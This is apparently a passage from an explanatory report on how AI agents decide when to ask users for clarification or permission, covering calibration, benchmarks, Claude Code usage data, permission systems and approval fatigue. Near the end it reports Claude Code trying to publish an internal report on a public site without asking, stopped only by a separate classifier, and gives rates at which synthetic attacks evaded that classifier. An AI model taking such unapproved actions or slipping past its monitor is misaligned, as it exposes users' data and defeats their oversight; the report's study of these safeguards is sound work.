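KnowNo's guarantee holds on average over cases like those used for calibration. Suppose 80% of the calibration instructions are clear and 20% are vague. The right action is on the list in 95% of the clear cases and 45% of the vague ones, which averages 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. If the robot then moves to a household where 60% of the instructions are vague, the rate falls to 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 45% = 65%, and the robot has no way to detect the drop.

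Confidence-Based Autonomy, the earlier robot learner, measured how far each new situation was from its demonstrations. KnowNo does not measure this, although option E lets the model indicate that its own suggestions are inadequate. A designer could recalibrate the robot for each household, but labeling 400 cases took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

The guarantee also treats all errors alike. A metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as a block on the wrong side of a bowl, so a designer who cares about the difference has to set a stricter target for dangerous tasks. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume the text given to the model describes the objects correctly, the robot can carry out its plan, and the person answers faithfully. In the kitchen, the plan was right in 87% of the tasks, but the robot completed only 76%.

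Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy's 2026 robot applied conformal prediction to predicted outcomes instead of written plans, so its decision to ask also depended on what it could physically do.

### Coding agents with incomplete instructions

A request to a coding agent often leaves out something important, such as which browser a bug occurs in. The agent can find some missing facts by reading the code or running tests, but others are known only to the person who made the request.

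*Ambig-SWE* (2025) tested agents on incomplete versions of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real problems from open-source software projects. It examined whether the models noticed that an instruction was incomplete, asked well-aimed questions, and benefited from the answers. The models had trouble telling complete instructions from incomplete ones. When they exchanged messages with the user about an incomplete task, they obtained vital information and performed up to 74% better than without interaction.

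If that is a relative gain, as the wording suggests, an agent that solved 20 of 100 incomplete tasks alone would solve about 35 after asking. The reported gain is the best case, but it indicates that noticing the missing information was a bigger obstacle than using the reply.

An agent that can't tell which instructions are incomplete could ask about all of them, but this would burden its user with unnecessary questions. Suppose 30 of 100 tasks have incomplete instructions, and asking raises the success rate on those from 20% to 35% without affecting the other 70. The agent would then complete 4.5 more tasks on average. Asking one question about every task takes about 22 questions per extra success, while asking only about the incomplete ones takes fewer than 7.

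*ClarEval* (2026) focuses on the quality of an agent's questions. Its developers used prompts to rewrite clear programming problems in three ambiguous forms, one of which keeps the program's purpose but removes the specific logic. They also used the prompts to produce the information an agent would need to recover the original task, so that evaluators can compare the agent's questions with it. The benchmark measures how well an agent infers what the user wants, clarifies technical details and avoids wasted exchanges.

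*ClarEval* instructs the agent to ask clarifying questions whenever a request is ambiguous or lacks critical details, so it measures how well an agent asks more than whether it would ask unprompted. The phone agents in *AmbiBench* handled a dialogue well once it had begun but seldom started one. An agent could therefore do well on *ClarEval* and still ask nothing when its user forgets to invite questions.

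*Asking What Matters* uses rewards to improve the questions themselves, so as to reduce the burden on users. SRI's researchers had a similar aim when they weighed the value of each question against the teacher's effort. Two other benchmarks from 2026 are *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which tests whether agents know when to ask for help, and *SWE-Clar*, which has them write new software for clients whose requirements are incomplete. Writing new software is harder in one respect, because there is no existing code that might show what the client wants.

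### How often working agents stop

Experiments control what is missing from an instruction, but they don't show how often agents ask in ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides some evidence from late 2025 and early 2026 on Claude Code, the company's coding agent.

In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. This pattern would be expected from a system with some ability to judge its own uncertainty, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Product features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it starts, may also affect the count.

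The table shows the most common reasons for stopping. The last column groups them by what the agent needed from the person.

| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops | What it needed |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | A preference |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | A fact |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | A fact or preference |
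| To request missing credentials or access | 12% | Access |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

By this grouping, at least 69% of the stops were attempts to fill a knowledge gap, and 23% were requests for access or permission. Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the conversations by hand.

People's reasons for interrupting show some of the gaps that the agent missed. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. New users interrupted in about 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work between a person's messages) and experienced users in about 9%. If the 32% applies to both groups, people supplied missing information or a correction in roughly 2 or 3 of every 100 turns. The agent probably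 missed more gaps than this, since people can interrupt only for problems they notice.

Experienced users supervised individual actions less but interrupted more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions this share had passed 40%. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving every step to intervening when something goes wrong.

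That method requires them to keep watching. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Someone who returns after 45 minutes can correct the result but can't prevent a mistake made in the second minute.

### Permission and missing knowledge

Agents also ask when a rule requires it, even if they know exactly what to do. Claude Code's original default settings made users approve each action, however sure the agent was. Unlike questions about a knowledge gap, these requests depend on the type of action rather than on what the agent knows.

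The personal agents that companies released in 2026 rely heavily on users' permission. Meta (2026) states that its agent, Muse, checks with the user before sensitive actions such as sending an email or making a purchase. Users choose which apps Muse can connect to and what it may do in each, such as only reading their email or also sending messages. Muse also shows users everything it has done and plans to do.

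A separate agent called Sentinel, running on the same machine as Muse, checks Muse's proposed actions before they reach the internet. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Sentinel can allow an action, block it or ask the user to approve it. It resembles the safety checker in GILA, the airspace planner, except that Sentinel can also consult a person.

OpenAI's agents, called dots, use a similar arrangement. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users give a dot goals and define what it can do on its own. They can set Custom Rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot finds that a television its user bought recently is now $300 cheaper, looks up the store's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves.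 Purchases through ChatGPT's Wallet feature also need the user's approval, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026).

The permission settings OpenAI describes for apps connected to ChatGPT include "Always ask", which makes ChatGPT ask before it reads information or makes changes, and "Allow read actions", which lets it read without asking. These settings are about as coarse as the permission rules in CALO, the earlier office assistant.

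Coarse rules still work when the agent is confidently wrong. Suppose an agent has to email an auditor named Chris, knows two people with that name, and is certain that the wrong one is the auditor. A confidence test would let the email go out. If the agent needed permission for every email, a person could catch the mistake, as long as the request showed the recipient's full name and the person read it.

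The contents of a request matter as much as its timing. In its guidance for an agent called Grok Bot, xAI suggests telling the agent to show the current value, the proposed value and the expected effect before asking for approval of a change. xAI also advises users to check an action's target and scope before approving it.

Permission rules don't help when an agent lacks information it needs before it reaches an action that requires permission. An agent may spend a week searching for an apartment on the assumption that its user needs a parking space. Reading listings requires no permission, so no rule makes the agent ask about parking. The agent first asks for permission when it is ready to contact a landlord, and its request doesn't mention the cheaper apartments without parking that it ruled out.

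### Approval by habit

A permission request protects people only if they read it carefully before answering. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved nearly all of them too.

Anthropic tested people's attention directly in an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. They caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

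The alternative was auto mode, in which a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. People caught only 6 that it allowed, so having a person review every command as well would have raised the total to 943.

The testers were working in an artificial environment, and people may take more care with their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Even so, the difference is large. Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, had a blocked action in only about 10% of its sessions, which suggests that the classifier's high catch rate doesn't come from blocking almost everything.

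Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and takes ten hours to repair, and that each prompt takes five seconds of a person's time. A thousand prompts then take 83 minutes. If the person catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, the prompts save an average of 82 minutes of repairs, about as much time as they take. At the 5% rate seen late in a session, they save only 30 minutes. The standard rule for asking assumes that the person gives a considered answer, but here the answers get worse as the person is asked more questions.

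Claude Code's users rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to perform individual actions. Users reviewing a plan can say what they want, which they know better than the agent does. To review a single command, they have to inspect technical details, usually in the middle of other work.

By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off the permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), and a quarter of sessions began with the checks off. One reason OpenAI gives for not limiting its agents to a strict list of approved websites is that frequent warnings and false alarms can train people to click through prompts without thinking.

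Auto mode involves the user less often. When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it returns to manual approval. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude Code tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site without asking first. Only the classifier, which is separate from the agent, caught the mistake. It blocked the action and asked the user what to do next.

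The classifier also makes mistakes. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, supplied synthetic attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. It missed 12% of them before Anthropic improved it and 7% afterward. Anthropic recommends that people continue to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### When nobody answers

Personal agents work while their users are asleep or busy, so many of their requests will wait. Electric Elves, the office assistants that moved meetings, made some of their worst mistakes by acting alone after five minutes without a reply. Today's products have different policies. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* reports that OpenAI's agent could sometimes proceed if the user gave no feedback. xAI's Grok Bot waits for an answer if the request comes up in a chat that the user is in, but a request from work that started without the user, such as a scheduled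 routine, expires after about ten minutes.

An expired request leaves the action unapproved, which avoids the Elves' mistake of acting without consent. But ten minutes is a short time for someone who isn't expecting a question. If people responded as slowly as the Elves' users did on their handheld computers, only about 15% would reply within ten minutes. People probably check their phones sooner now, though not at night.

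Whether an agent should ask first depends on whether the user can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do. If an agent files a document in the wrong folder, its user can move it later, so the agent could go ahead and report what it did. Sending an email usually can't be undone, so the agent has more reason to ask first. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents using Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though nearly half of the sample was software work and Claude did the classifying. If that share is typical, agents could wait for a person's answer in only a small part of their work.

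Waiting is not always safe either, because a request may expire when a job is half finished. xAI notes that an approval controls the proposed action but doesn't undo work already done. Suppose that one evening an agent gets permission to buy a nonrefundable flight and buys it, then asks at midnight whether to book the last hotel room near the conference. The request expires, and in the morning the traveler has a flight but nowhere to stay. The agent could have avoided this by checking the whole plan before buying anything and asking about the flight and hotel together.
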